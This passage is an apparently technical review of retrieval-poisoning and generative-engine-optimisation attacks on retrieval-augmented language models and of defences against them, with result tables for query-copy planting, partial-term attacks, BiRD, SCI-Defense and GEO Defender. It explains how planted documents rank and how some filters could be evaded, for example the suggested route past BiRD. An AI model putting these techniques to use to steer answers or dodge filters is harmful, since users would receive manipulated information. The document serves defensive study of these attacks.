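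For each query, the experimenters planted one, three or five documents. Some contained only a copy of the query. Others added an instruction to the language model, such as an order to reverse its text, or harmless filler. In the main test, the only planted documents in the index were those for the query being tested, so five of them made up 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. The retrievers were BM25, LSA and a hybrid of the two, with BGE-small as a check. The table shows results for five planted documents that each combined the query with an instruction.

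| Retriever | SciFact nDCG@10, clean | SciFact, attacked | Exposure | NFCorpus nDCG@10, clean | NFCorpus, attacked | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | .662 | .255 | 100% | .308 | .181 | 87.6% |
| LSA | .295 | .119 | 100% | .221 | .131 | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | .465 | .183 | 100% | .267 | .160 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | .713 | .271 | 100% | .345 | .205 | 98.8% |

The hybrid retriever performed much worse than BM25 on clean data because it merged BM25's list with a weaker one. This affects how to interpret the overlap rule's results, which Sung and colleagues report only for the hybrid.

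The experiment did not have a language model generate answers. With the hybrid on SciFact, 54.7% of attacked queries still had a relevant document in the top ten alongside the planted ones, and a model might have relied on that document and ignored the rest.

### What makes them rank

The copied query caused nearly all of the drop in nDCG@10. With BM25 on SciFact, adding an instruction to the copy did not change the score. On NFCorpus, it raised the score by .004, so documents with the instruction did slightly less damage than bare copies.

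The added text affected the other retrievers more. On NFCorpus, nDCG@10 was .045 higher for LSA and .068 higher for BGE-small when the planted documents included an instruction than when they contained only the query. This is probably because text on another subject moves a document's vector away from the query's.

To test whether instructions have a special effect on ranking, Sung and colleagues replaced them with passages of the same length from unrelated documents in the collection. BM25 ranked the two versions almost identically. LSA and the hybrid ranked the versions with instructions higher, and on NFCorpus LSA's target exposure was 13.3 percentage points higher with instructions. The researchers do not conclude that retrievers favour malicious instructions, because the replacement passages also changed the rankings and matched the instructions only in length. A defender who removed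 the instruction would still face most of the ranking problem.

A second test added the documents planted for every query to the index at once. NFCorpus then contained 1,615 planted documents, 30.8% of the index. LSA returned an average of 7.2 planted documents in each top ten, many of them written for other queries. Documents written for other queries are harder for the overlap rule to catch, because they copy a different question and may share only a word or two with the current one. The reported results for the rule do not cover this case.

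### How much of the query an attacker needs

Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only two or four of a query's terms, followed by an instruction. They excluded very common words and words shorter than three letters. In one version they chose the rarest terms, which requires statistics about the collection, and in another they chose terms at random. The table shows the hybrid retriever's results for random terms, with five planted documents per query.

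| Queries | Average number of terms | Share of query known, two terms | Exposure | Share known, four terms | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, eight or more terms (162 queries) | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

The NFCorpus results are weak evidence about attackers who know only part of the query, even though they look the most alarming at two terms. Two terms covered the whole query for 57.6% of NFCorpus queries, and four terms covered it for 90.7%.

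The long SciFact queries are a fairer test. Copying two random terms, a fifth of the query on average, put a planted document in the top ten for 39.5% of these queries, and copying four did so for 89.5%. Someone who writes about a subject will probably use several of the words in any question about it without having to guess the question, so the partial attack is more plausible than the exact copy. However, Sung and colleagues present these conditions as stress tests and do not estimate how common they are. They also allow the attacker five documents written for each query, which is generous.

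Partial copies are also hard to detect with the overlap rule. On the long queries, documents with four random query terms contained about 40% of the query's terms, and many honest documents on the subject contain at least as many.

### What each threshold removes

Sung and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95 and describe the results for 0.95 and 0.40 in most detail. Any document that the rule rejects at 0.95 is also rejected at 0.40, so exposure to full copies is zero at both. Each cell below gives the SciFact result first and the NFCorpus result second.

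| Threshold | Exposure, full query copied | Exposure, four terms copied | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% / 91.0% | 94.0% / 90.1% | .465 / .267 |
| 0.95 | 0% / 0% | 78.0% / 22.3% | .440 / .134 |
| 0.40 | 0% / 0% | 5.3% / 0.3% | .082 / .065 |

The unfiltered four-term figures are for random terms. Sung and colleagues do not specify whether the filtered figures are for random or rare terms, so the comparison in that column is approximate.

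The zeros are unsurprising, because a document that contains the whole query has an overlap of 1 by definition, and any threshold up to 1 will reject it. Sung and colleagues therefore call the rule "attack-matched" and do not treat the result as evidence of a broadly effective detector. The experiment does measure the harm to honest documents.

On SciFact, that harm is small at 0.95. The filter lowers nDCG@10 by about 5% when there is no attack, from .465 to .440, and raises it from .183 to .440 under attack. If attackers planted five copies for each query they targeted, the filter would improve average nDCG@10 once they targeted more than about 9% of queries.

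On NFCorpus the same threshold halves the clean score, from .267 to .134. Under attack, the score is .138 with the filter and .160 without it, so by this measure the filter does more damage than the attack. An operator might still accept the loss, because nDCG@10 treats a planted document as merely irrelevant, and a user who believes one could come to more harm than a user who gets poor results. The filter also left 3.4% to 4.0% of NFCorpus queries (11 to 13 of 323) with fewer than ten documents.

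Query length probably explains most of the difference. A relevant document rarely contains every term of a twelve-word claim, so few honest SciFact documents reach 0.95. But a two-term query allows only a few possible scores, and a document that contains both terms scores 1. With a single-term query, the rule keeps only documents that do not contain the term. The rule therefore does the most harm on short queries, which are also the easiest for an attacker to guess in full and copy.

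Lowering the threshold to 0.40 stops most partial copies, but it also reduces clean nDCG@10 by 82% on SciFact and 76% on NFCorpus, which no operator could accept. Sung and colleagues found no threshold that worked well on both collections, and they present their results as measurements, not recommended settings. They did not report results for the rule with BGE-small, whose clean rankings were much better than the hybrid's and might therefore worsen more.

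### Why diversity reranking did not help

Five copies of the same question are nearly identical to one another, so a defender might try to remove the duplicates. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard reranking method, selects documents one at a time and gives each remaining document d the score

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

where S is the set of documents already selected, rel is relevance to the query and sim is similarity between two documents. Sung and colleagues set λ to 0.7 and measured similarity with LSA vectors.

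Under attack by full copies, target exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus, largely because MMR makes its first selection on relevance alone, and the most relevant document is often a planted copy. MMR can push down only the copies that come after it. For example, a second copy with a relevance of 1 and a similarity of 1 to the first scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an honest document with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.47.

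Moving duplicates down did improve the order of results, raising nDCG@10 from .183 to .234 on SciFact and from .160 to .164 on NFCorpus. Outside an attack, it may worsen the order. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered nDCG@10 in collections focused on one domain, where several good documents may well resemble one another. Stricter removal of duplicates would not solve the problem, since a single planted document was enough to reach 100% exposure on SciFact.

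### Overlap is also evidence of relevance

The overlap rule rejects documents for a property that retrievers are right to reward. Two of the principles that researchers have set out for sensible ranking describe overlap almost exactly. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021), the first is that a document containing two query terms should rank above one of equal length containing only one of them, if the terms are equally distinctive. The second is that if they are not, the document with the more distinctive term should rank higher. *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2022) gives a version for longer queries, in which a document's score rises with the number of rare query terms it contains. The overlap formula also gives its highest scores to the documents these principles favour.

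*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, notes that documents which match several query terms are generally more likely to be relevant. Thakur and colleagues give examples from their test collections. For the Bing search "what fruit is native to australia", the relevant passage describes "a rare passion fruit native to Australia". A paper that answers "what is the origin of COVID-19" has both "origin" and "COVID-19" in its title. Both documents have an overlap of 1, so the rule would reject them at every threshold that Sung and colleagues tried.

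*From Association to Causation* ran into the same difficulty with a method that reorders documents instead of rejecting them. Its program removes the keywords in each document that match the query or are close to it in meaning, then scores the document by how well the remaining keywords fit the query. A page that only repeats the query's words therefore ranks lower. In the paper's small collection of stuffed documents, this improved the average rank of the answer from 2.88 to 1.25.

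The method sharply reduced retrieval quality on ordinary collections, cutting nDCG@10 from .642 to .157 on SciFact and from .317 to .136 on NFCorpus. *From Association to Causation* explains that relevant documents in such collections typically share the query's vocabulary, so removing the shared words removes the evidence of relevance. Because the paper comes from a different research group and tests a different rule, it supports the view that the losses in the Sung experiment were not just a result of badly chosen thresholds.

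It also checked whether average keyword overlap could at least show that a collection contains stuffed documents. The median overlap between queries and their top ten results was between 0.21 and 0.37 on three ordinary collections, and between 0.25 and 0.46 on the stuffed themes. These ranges overlap too much to tell the two kinds apart, and a count of matching words does not measure whether the documents are relevant.

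Benchmarks may exaggerate the damage somewhat. Thakur and colleagues point out that the people who built many of these collections used word-based search to find candidate documents. Relevant documents that use other words may therefore have no label. When the overlap rule replaces a labelled document with a useful but unlabelled one, nDCG@10 falls, though a reader might not notice the difference. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are incomplete. Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, measured an unweighted version of query overlap in relevant documents and found that BM25 tended to beat embedding models where overlap was high, as it was on SciFact. But missing labels seem unlikely to account for a fall from .465 to .082, and the Bing example shows that honest answers do overlap with the query.

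Some operators raise the overlap themselves by adding predicted queries to documents before indexing them. *Doc2Query--* (2023) builds on this established technique, in which a model predicts queries that a document might answer. Thakur and colleagues generated 40 such queries per document in their tests. Operators who use this technique have to compute overlap on the original text, or the rule will reject documents because of the added queries.

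### Adding a second signal

Requiring more than shared words can reduce the harm. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter against PoisonedRAG texts that considers the answer as well as the question. A small language model reads the query with one retrieved document and drafts an answer. The filter then counts how often the document uses words that resemble those in the query or the draft, and divides this count by the number of distinct words in the document.

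A planted text with 30 different words and 18 occurrences of such words scores 0.6. A long article with 400 different words and 40 such occurrences scores 0.1, even if it contains every word of the query. This fixes the overlap rule's error on the long handbook, but a short FAQ entry that repeats the question and answers it correctly could still score as high as the planted text. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold can discard legitimate documents. Their filter also has to run the small model once for every retrieved document, while the overlap rule needs only a word count.

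*SearchInject*, which shares three authors with the Sung paper, looked for instructions as the second signal. It used the same procedure, skipping suspicious documents and continuing down the list, here with 100 candidates from SciFact. One version of its filter used only signs of search manipulation, including query terms in the title, repetition and copied passages. Another used only the likelihood that the text contained an instruction to the model, and a third combined both with the document's relevance score. The figures are averages over three retrievers.

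| Signals used | Target exposure | Change in clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search manipulation only | 14.4% | −.111 |
| Instructions only | 41.7% | −.007 |
| Combined | 14.9% | −.001 |

The combined filter stopped almost as many planted documents as filtering on manipulation signs alone, and it left clean rankings almost intact. The comparison is not quite fair because the three versions had different false-positive rates, but the difference in lost ranking quality is large. A legitimate FAQ entry repeats the question but rarely contains instructions to a language model, so a filter that requires both repetition and manipulation signs does not reject it.

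That advantage depends on the planted document containing an instruction, as every one in the *SearchInject* test did. The combined filter might let through a page that repeats the question and then gives a false answer in plain prose, with no instruction.

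## Detecting documents that do not answer the query they match

Query overlap cannot distinguish a page that copies a question from one that answers it. A defender can instead check whether a document that scores as relevant to a query also answers it.

### Mismatch, stuffing and falsehood

A document is a mismatch only if the retriever scores it high for a query it does not answer. A page on tax law does not answer the query "does zinc shorten a cold?", but it is not a mismatch because the retriever scores it low and the language model never receives it. The table applies the definition to four texts that could all rank high for the zinc query.

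| Text | Answers the query? | Mismatch? | Manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, pasted above an advertisement for car insurance | No | Yes | Yes |
| A seller's page that repeats "zinc" and "cold" thirty times but reports the trial results correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| An honest article on whether zinc prevents colds | No | Yes | No |
| A fluent article that falsely claims zinc ends a cold overnight | Yes, falsely | No | Yes |

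A perfect mismatch detector would therefore miss two of the three manipulated texts and flag the honest one. Missing the seller's page does little harm, because the page gives a correct answer. Missing the false article is more serious. That article has the same form as Germain's hot-dog article and the persuasive PoisonedRAG texts.

Wrongly flagging an article on prevention usually does little harm when the question is about duration, because the article is a weak source for that question. The mistake does more harm when no single document holds the whole answer. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, and a strict test could reject both because neither answers the question alone.

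Even so, a good mismatch test would improve on the overlap rule. A perfect test would reject every document that Sung and colleagues planted, because none contained an answer, and would keep the legitimate FAQ entry.

### Relevance models miss pasted queries

*Illusions of Relevance* tested whether retrievers and rerankers, which are meant to estimate relevance, give low scores to documents like the car-insurance advertisement. It used web-search queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of short passages. The models were five embedding retrievers, four rerankers and two language models acting as judges, which scored each passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3.

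For each test, the experimenters added a single manipulated passage. Sometimes they inserted the query, or just its keywords, into a random passage or a string of scrambled words. Other times they inserted a random sentence from elsewhere into a relevant passage. The table gives the percentage of manipulated passages that reached the top five or, for the two judges, scored at least 2. All insertions are at the start of the passage.

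| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled words | Random sentence, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever) | 1.6 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
| E5, fine-tuned (retriever) | 0.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 36.9 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| MonoT5-base (reranker) | 26.6 | 61.2 | 65.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.9 |
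| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 59.5 |

Adding one copy of the query to a random passage rarely put it in the top five for these two retrievers, but adding three copies did so for more than 40% of passages. A simplified model shows why repetition helps. Suppose an encoder averaged the meanings of a passage's parts, and the query and the unrelated text pointed at right angles to each other. A passage with one part query to three parts unrelated text would have a cosine of 0.32 with the query. With three parts of each, the cosine would be 0.71. Real encoders do not simply average, but their scores seem to rise with matching text in much the same way.

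The rerankers, supposedly more accurate, did worse than the retrievers on single copies. The comparison is uneven because the manipulated passage competed with the whole collection in the retriever tests but with only 100 BM25 results in the reranker tests. Larger models were not reliably safer either. With three copies in scrambled text, the large version of MonoT5 ranked 72.8% of passages in the top five, compared with 65.6% for the base version.

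GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or more to at most 0.2% of the passages containing a pasted query, wherever the query was inserted. The Llama judge was nearly as robust, except that it gave 22.3% of scrambled passages a score of at least 2 when keywords came at the end. *Illusions of Relevance* notes that earlier work had sometimes fooled GPT-4 with inserted queries, so the result may depend on the model and the prompt. Still, a language-model judge looks like the best available test for pasted queries, though it requires a model call for every document it checks.

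### An unrelated sentence in a relevant passage

Judges failed on the opposite manipulation, in which a random sentence is placed before a relevant passage. GPT-4o gave these passages a perfect 3 in 53.2% of cases and at least 2 in 97.9%. Adding a second random sentence slightly raised both figures. The attacker can also generate a relevant passage instead of finding one to copy. When GPT-4o wrote a 100-word answer to the query and the experimenters put a random sentence in front, the GPT-4o judge gave 98.6% of the results a perfect score.

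A score of 2 is easy to defend because the passage still answers the query, but a perfect score is harder to defend when the opening sentence is about something else. The inserted sentence is dangerous because it reaches the language model along with the useful text and could be an advertisement or an instruction. To catch it, a detector would have to check whether each sentence belongs in the passage, because a single score for the whole document doesn't show which sentences are out of place.

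GPT-4o was somewhat stricter about hateful insertions, giving them a perfect score in 41.4% of cases, compared with 63.1% for ordinary sentences of similar length. Most of the retrievers and rerankers did not penalise hateful insertions.

*Illusions of Relevance* also trained a small classifier on examples of both manipulations. On seven test sets, it missed at most 2.2% of passages with an inserted query or keywords and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.2% of ordinary passages. It missed at most 1% of inserted sentences on six of the sets, but 8.9% on TREC-COVID, a set of scientific papers. These results are good, but the tests used the same kinds of manipulation as the training examples.

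Detection is sensitive to the choice of training examples. A second classifier, trained the same way except that the inserted sentences were hateful, missed up to 11.6% of pasted queries. It also flagged 12.6% of the ordinary passages in FiQA, a collection of informal writing on finance, possibly because coarse language there resembled the hateful examples.

### BiRD: searching in both directions

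Calling a language model for every document is slow, so some defences look for signs of mismatch in the retriever's output. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses each retrieved document as a query and compares the results with those of the user's query. The method has four steps.

1. The retriever ranks documents for the user's query and keeps the top 20. This is the forward ranking, and each document's similarity to the query is its relevance.
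2. The program takes each of the 20 documents in turn, searches the index with that document's text, and keeps the top 20 results, leaving out the document itself. This is the document's backward ranking.
3. The program compares the order of the documents that appear in both rankings. The agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
4. The program divides the document's relevance by one minus its agreement, and removes the document if the result is above 2.5.

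If the two rankings share n documents, and δ is the difference between a document's places in them, the agreement and the final score are

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad S=\frac{\text{relevance}}{1-\rho}$$

The agreement stays between −1 and 1 only if the program renumbers the shared documents from 1 in each list, as in this example. Suppose the forward ranking begins with three planted documents, P1, P2 and P3, then three honest ones, H1, H2 and H3. A search with the text of P1 returns P2, P3, H1, H3 and H2. All five are in the forward ranking, and only H2 and H3 have swapped places, so the agreement is 0.9. If P1 has a relevance of 0.8, its score is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the filter removes it.

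Searching with the text of H1 returns H3, P2 and H2, mixed with documents that the user's query did not retrieve. The agreement on the three shared documents is −0.5. H1 has a relevance of 0.7, so it scores 0.7/1.5 = 0.47 and stays.

### Why planted documents should behave differently

An attacker who wants five texts to rank for one question has to place all of them close to that question in the retriever's vector space, which also places them close to one another. Using one planted text as the search query therefore returns the other four near the top, followed by roughly the same documents that the question retrieves. Legitimate documents come from many writers with different purposes, so using one of them as the query returns a different set of documents from the question's.

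Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in a pilot test that mixed five planted documents per question with the 20 most relevant honest ones. It appeared with three retrievers and two attacks, PoisonedRAG and an attack designed to shift opinions on a topic. In a plot of the vectors for HotpotQA, the planted documents formed tight clusters while the honest ones were spread out.

Any text very close to the query will produce a ranking similar to the query's own, whoever wrote it. A legitimate FAQ entry that repeats the question could therefore have both high relevance and high agreement, the two things BiRD penalises. BiRD treats closeness to the query and to similar documents as a sign of manipulation, much as the overlap rule treats shared words, and does not check whether a document contains an answer.

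The formula can also penalise honest documents by chance. If two rankings share only two documents, their agreement is either 1 or −1. An agreement of 1 makes the denominator zero and leaves the score with no upper limit, so the filter would remove the document just because those two shared documents appear in the same order in both rankings. Gao and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

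### How well BiRD works

The main experiments used three question sets, three retrievers and three small open language models, with five planted documents per question. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the attacker's answer, and an output counted as correct if it contained the right answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with the Contriever retriever.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BiRD | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, BiRD | Accuracy without attack, no defence | Accuracy without attack, BiRD |
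|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 89% | 16% | 34% | 62% | 77% | 62% |
| MS MARCO | 85% | 24% | 49% | 71% | 81% | 60% |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 24% | 29% | 69% | 66% | 57% |

BiRD sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success, but less so with some combinations of retriever, language model and dataset. With the DPR retriever and Llama-3.1 on HotpotQA, for example, it lowered attack success only from 90% to 51%.

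Without an attack, BiRD lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across all 27 combinations of question set, retriever and model, and by as much as 22. In 20 of the 27 combinations, the defended system answered more questions correctly under attack than without one. The paper does not discuss this result, but a likely reason is that when there are no planted documents to remove, the filter removes the legitimate documents closest to the query, which are often the best ones.

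Testing the two signals separately supports the concern about closeness. Removing every document whose relevance exceeded 0.85, without any backward search, cut attack success on HotpotQA from 93% to 34%. Agreement alone cut it to 52%, and the combined score cut it to 24%. Much of the protection on HotpotQA therefore came from rejecting documents too similar to the query. The backward search mattered more on NQ, where relevance alone left attack success at 53% and the combined score cut it to 16%.

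BiRD did almost nothing against planted instructions to the language model. On MS MARCO, these attacks succeeded 22% to 27% of the time with BiRD, depending on the retriever, and 26% of the time with no defence, whichever retriever was used. Gao and colleagues report that BiRD had the lowest attack success rate of four defences, but that comparison leaves out the undefended system. The other three defences made the attacks more successful.

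The extra searches added 0.9 seconds per query on average, on a machine with four graphics processors. Two of the rival defences took tens of seconds for many queries because they call the language model repeatedly. An operator could save time by calculating all similarities between documents in advance, as the paper suggests, but the full table for PoisonedRAG's index of 2.68 million Wikipedia texts would hold about 7 trillion numbers. Storing only each document's nearest neighbours would take far less space, though the operator would have to update the lists as documents were added or removed.

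Gao and colleagues varied the number of planted documents from zero to five and the length of the forward ranking from 10 to 50, and found that the defence still helped. They did not test an attacker who knows about BiRD. The formula suggests one way to evade it. If a document's backward ranking shares fewer than two documents with the forward ranking, the agreement counts as 0 and the score equals the relevance. When relevance is measured by cosine similarity, the score is then at most 1, so the document always passes. An attacker might exploit this by adding enough text on another subject to change what the backward search returns, while keeping enough of the query to rank. The added text would probably lower the document's rank, but nobody has measured by how much.

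### Scoring what is left after the query's words

The reordering method in *From Association to Causation* comes closer to testing for an answer, because it scores a document only on the words that do not match the query. On a page with the zinc query pasted into it, the remaining words might be "premium", "driver" and "collision". In a report of a trial, they might be "placebo", "lozenge" and "symptoms", which are more closely related to the query.

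The program extracts up to 15 weighted keywords from each document. It puts a keyword in set A if the keyword also occurs in the query, or if its embedding has a cosine of at least 0.6 with that of a query keyword. The remaining keywords form set B. The document's score is the cosine between the query's embedding E(q) and the weighted average of the embeddings of the words in B:

$$s(d)=\cos\left(E(q),\ \frac{\sum_{t\in B}\lambda_t E(t)}{\sum_{t\in B}\lambda_t}\right)$$

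where λ_t is the weight of keyword t.

The paper calls this a causal relation. In its model, the shared words A influence both the query and the document, while the remaining words B influence both the document and the ideal answer. Selecting a document that depends on both A and B can create a statistical association between them, even if they were independent before. Similarly, if a college admits people for either grades or sporting ability, the two can be related among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

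The argument is a weak basis for the formula, because selection can create a negative association as easily as a positive one. Among the college's students, those with poor grades tend to be good at sport. Similarly, a document that ranks high because of its shared words may be retrieved even if its remaining words are less relevant. The score is based on the opposite assumption, that the remaining words of good documents are similar to the query. *From Association to Causation* presents the causal model only as motivation and relies on experiments to justify the score.

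The main test of keyword stuffing used eight themes, five in Chinese and three in English. Each theme had one document with the answer, two stuffed documents, and some related and unrelated ones. The table gives mean ranks, so a good method has a low number in the first column and a high number in the second.

| Method | Document with the answer | Stuffed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2.88 | 2.00 |
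| Trained reranker | 2.63 | 2.06 |
| Causal score, exact matches only in A | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| Causal score, similar words also in A | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| Half causal score, half similarity | 1.38 | 3.13 |

The trained reranker, which has 568 million parameters, barely changed the stuffed documents' ranks, consistent with the reranker results in *Illusions of Relevance*. Removing only exact matches of the query's words left near-synonyms in B, and these made the stuffed documents look relevant.

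Eight answer documents and 16 stuffed ones are too few to estimate how well the method works elsewhere, and the researchers wrote the documents themselves. They also added the rule about similar words after seeing the exact-match version fail on these themes, so the best result comes from the same cases that prompted the rule. They say the test is meant to demonstrate the mechanism, not to estimate the size of the effect.

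A real example comes from a company's collection of 471 files. For a question about assessing the security of cross-border data transfers, the usual ranking put the relevant national guideline sixth, behind two documents about data from cars. The exact-match version moved the guideline into the top three and removed the car documents from the results. The car documents may not have been manipulated. Like the legitimate article on preventing colds, they often used the question's words but were about something else.

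The score does too badly on ordinary benchmarks to be used everywhere. Averaging it with similarity limits the damage, but nDCG@10 on SciFact still fell from .642 to .550, while the trained reranker raised it to .716. *From Association to Causation* therefore proposes a trial before deployment. An operator labels the right documents for about 30 sample queries and turns the method on only if it improves their ranking. In repeated random samples from three benchmarks, this trial correctly left the method off at least 95% of the time. The operator would need to repeat it as the collection changed. An attacker could also plant documents after the trial, or fill out a stuffed page with words like "placebo" and "symptoms". Such words may be relevant enough to score well without being close enough to the query to fall into set A. The paper did not test these attacks.

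### Text that fits the query and is not stuffed

Some manipulated documents show no mismatch with the query because they answer it and use its words naturally. A seller can rewrite a product listing to make a language model prefer it, for instance by arguing that the product beats every rival. Researchers call this practice generative engine optimisation (GEO). Defences against it have to examine how a text is written.

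*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for systems in which a language model ranks ten candidates. The filter applies three tests to each candidate and moves it to last place if any test flags it.

- Perplexity. GPT-2 measures how predictable each stretch of ten tokens is, and the filter flags texts with an extremely unpredictable stretch. This test is for optimised strings of characters.
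- Semantic integrity. A language model reads the text and scores, from 0 to 1, its use of five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and reasoning that leads the reader towards choosing the product.
- Comparison among candidates. The filter compares signs of relevance in each text with those in the other candidates, to catch listings that claim to suit everything.

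The second test accounts for nearly all of the filter's flags. It takes a weighted average of the five scores, but if the strongest device's score, m, is at least 0.65, the total rises to 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65). The filter flags totals of 0.55 or more. The model scores in steps of 0.1, so a single device at 0.8 is enough to flag a document, giving a total of 0.59, while one at 0.7 gives only 0.53.

In one test, an attacker added text that moved a car hose from tenth place to first for the query "PCV valve hose". The text described trying several named rivals and finding each one worse. It scored 0.9 for leading the reader to a conclusion, 0.8 for attacking competitors and 0.65 overall, and the filter moved the hose back to tenth.

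The main attacks came from a program that repeatedly rewrites a text until its rank improves. Some texts imitated step-by-step reasoning and others imitated customer reviews. The filter caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. Without the test for persuasive devices, detection fell to 1% or 2%.

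Detection was weaker outside shopping, where arguments for a page sound less like sales talk. On web pages about subjects such as health and law, the filter caught 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of reviews, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon listings. All these figures may overstate how well the filter works, because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and judged the texts. Using GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results, but it belongs to the same model family.

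### What the comparison among candidates adds

An earlier version of SCI-Defense measured how similar each listing's embedding was to those of competing listings. Used alone, this test wrongly flagged 74% of honest listings, since products of the same kind have similar descriptions. Yu and colleagues later found that combining it with the persuasion score reduced the number of blocked attacks from 449 to 348. Most attacks were not unusually similar to the other candidates, so the similarity score lowered their combined scores below the threshold. Yu and colleagues replaced the similarity test with the relevance comparison.

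This is also relevant to BiRD. Similarity between documents can reveal an attacker who plants five texts for the same question, because the texts form a cluster. A seller who edits one listing creates no cluster, so comparing the listing with its neighbours mostly shows that they are about the same kind of product.

The replacement helps only a little. On texts stuffed with search terms to appear relevant, it raised detection from 8.3% to 25%. It never flagged texts that used "use-case saturation", which means listing every user and situation a product might suit. The whole filter caught only 0.8% of those texts, and they still improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

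Yu and colleagues found other gaps when they applied common GEO rewrites to listings. The filter flagged 69.8% of texts with invented expert quotations, but only 12.7% of those with added citations, 2.7% of those with added statistics, 2.1% of those with a more authoritative tone and 1.9% of those stuffed with keywords. A keyword counter would catch more of the keyword-stuffed texts. The rewrites were much weaker attacks than the optimised arguments, and put the target in the top three for only 7% to 8% of queries.

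The optimised attacks had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts, so a length limit separated the two almost as well as SCI-Defense did. To check that SCI-Defense was not just measuring length, Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings. The persuasion score still distinguished the shortened attacks from honest text, but most of the successful ones fell below the threshold. Shortened attacks reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases without the defence and 15% to 19% with it. The researchers leave to future work a full test against attackers who know the scoring rules.

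The earlier version of SCI-Defense reported no false positives on a smaller test, after its designers raised a threshold that had wrongly flagged about 85% of honest car-parts listings. The later false-positive rate of 1.2% is more believable. Each flag comes with scores for the five devices, so a seller has something specific to appeal against.

### Training a reranker to prefer the original

Li and colleagues' system, GEO Defender, trains a reranker to prefer an original document to its optimised rewrite. It then gives the answering model written advice on which sources to trust, but does not flag documents.

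The training examples each contain a query, an honest document, a GEO rewrite of that document and a second honest document. A small set of added parameters adjusts the scores of an existing reranker, whose own parameters stay fixed. If π₀ is the share of preference that the original reranker gives a document among the candidates, and π is the share after the adjustment, training works on the change

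$$r(q,d)=\log\frac{\pi(d\mid q)}{\pi_0(d\mid q)}$$

Training pushes r higher for both honest documents than for the rewrite. Including the second honest document makes it harder for the reranker to succeed just by memorising differences between originals and their rewrites. A further term keeps r about equal for the two honest documents, so that their relative order changes little.

Some rewrites will still reach the answering model. To handle these, another language model compares successful and failed answers on the training examples and writes a short library of rules. Some rules describe warning signs, and others protect honest sources that show the same signs. The answering model receives the rules with the documents and can use a source normally, keep it only as a fallback, or ignore it.

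The training set had 36 attacks, made with three rewriting methods. The 616 test attacks used those three and four others, and each list of ten candidates contained one rewrite. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten document as a source. The figures are averages over five answering models, and the last column compares the use of unmanipulated documents with and without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Use of honest documents |
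|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The defence also worked against the four attack methods absent from training, though less evenly against two of them. GPT-5.5's scores for answer quality hardly changed. In a separate test with GPT-5.5 as the answering model, the trained reranker alone lowered attack success from 45.45% to 10.06%, and the rules alone lowered it to 10.39%. The rules alone also reduced the use of honest documents from 89.66% to 77.99%, so an operator using only one of the two would do better with the reranker.

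The rewritten documents kept their facts, so a "successful attack" in these results could be an answer that cites a true and relevant page. The tests show that GEO Defender makes a system cite optimised pages less often. They include no honest page that its owner had optimised, so the figures on honest documents do not cover that case. The reranker would presumably demote such a page just as it demotes an attacker's, because it receives only the query and the text.

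### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Yu and colleagues instruct the judging model to treat writing as manipulative when its structure serves to persuade or pressure the reader instead of informing. A listing may mention one safety certificate, but one that strings together endorsements and ends by telling the reader to buy gets a high manipulation score. For rewrites, they decided before seeing any results that inventing or inflating evidence and stuffing keywords were manipulation, while clearer wording, technical terms and better flow were legitimate. The filter flagged 1.7% of the legitimate rewrites.

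This distinction is practical because a program can apply it without knowing anything about the writer, but it misclassifies some texts. A customer who honestly prefers one hose to three others may write a review much like the attacker's, while a false statistic in a plain sentence counts as information. Removing appeals to authority from the score would have cut the false-positive rate from 1.2% to 0.5% without missing any more of the optimised attacks, which suggests that honest sellers use such appeals too. Yu and colleagues kept them in the score because one type of attack relies on invented endorsements.

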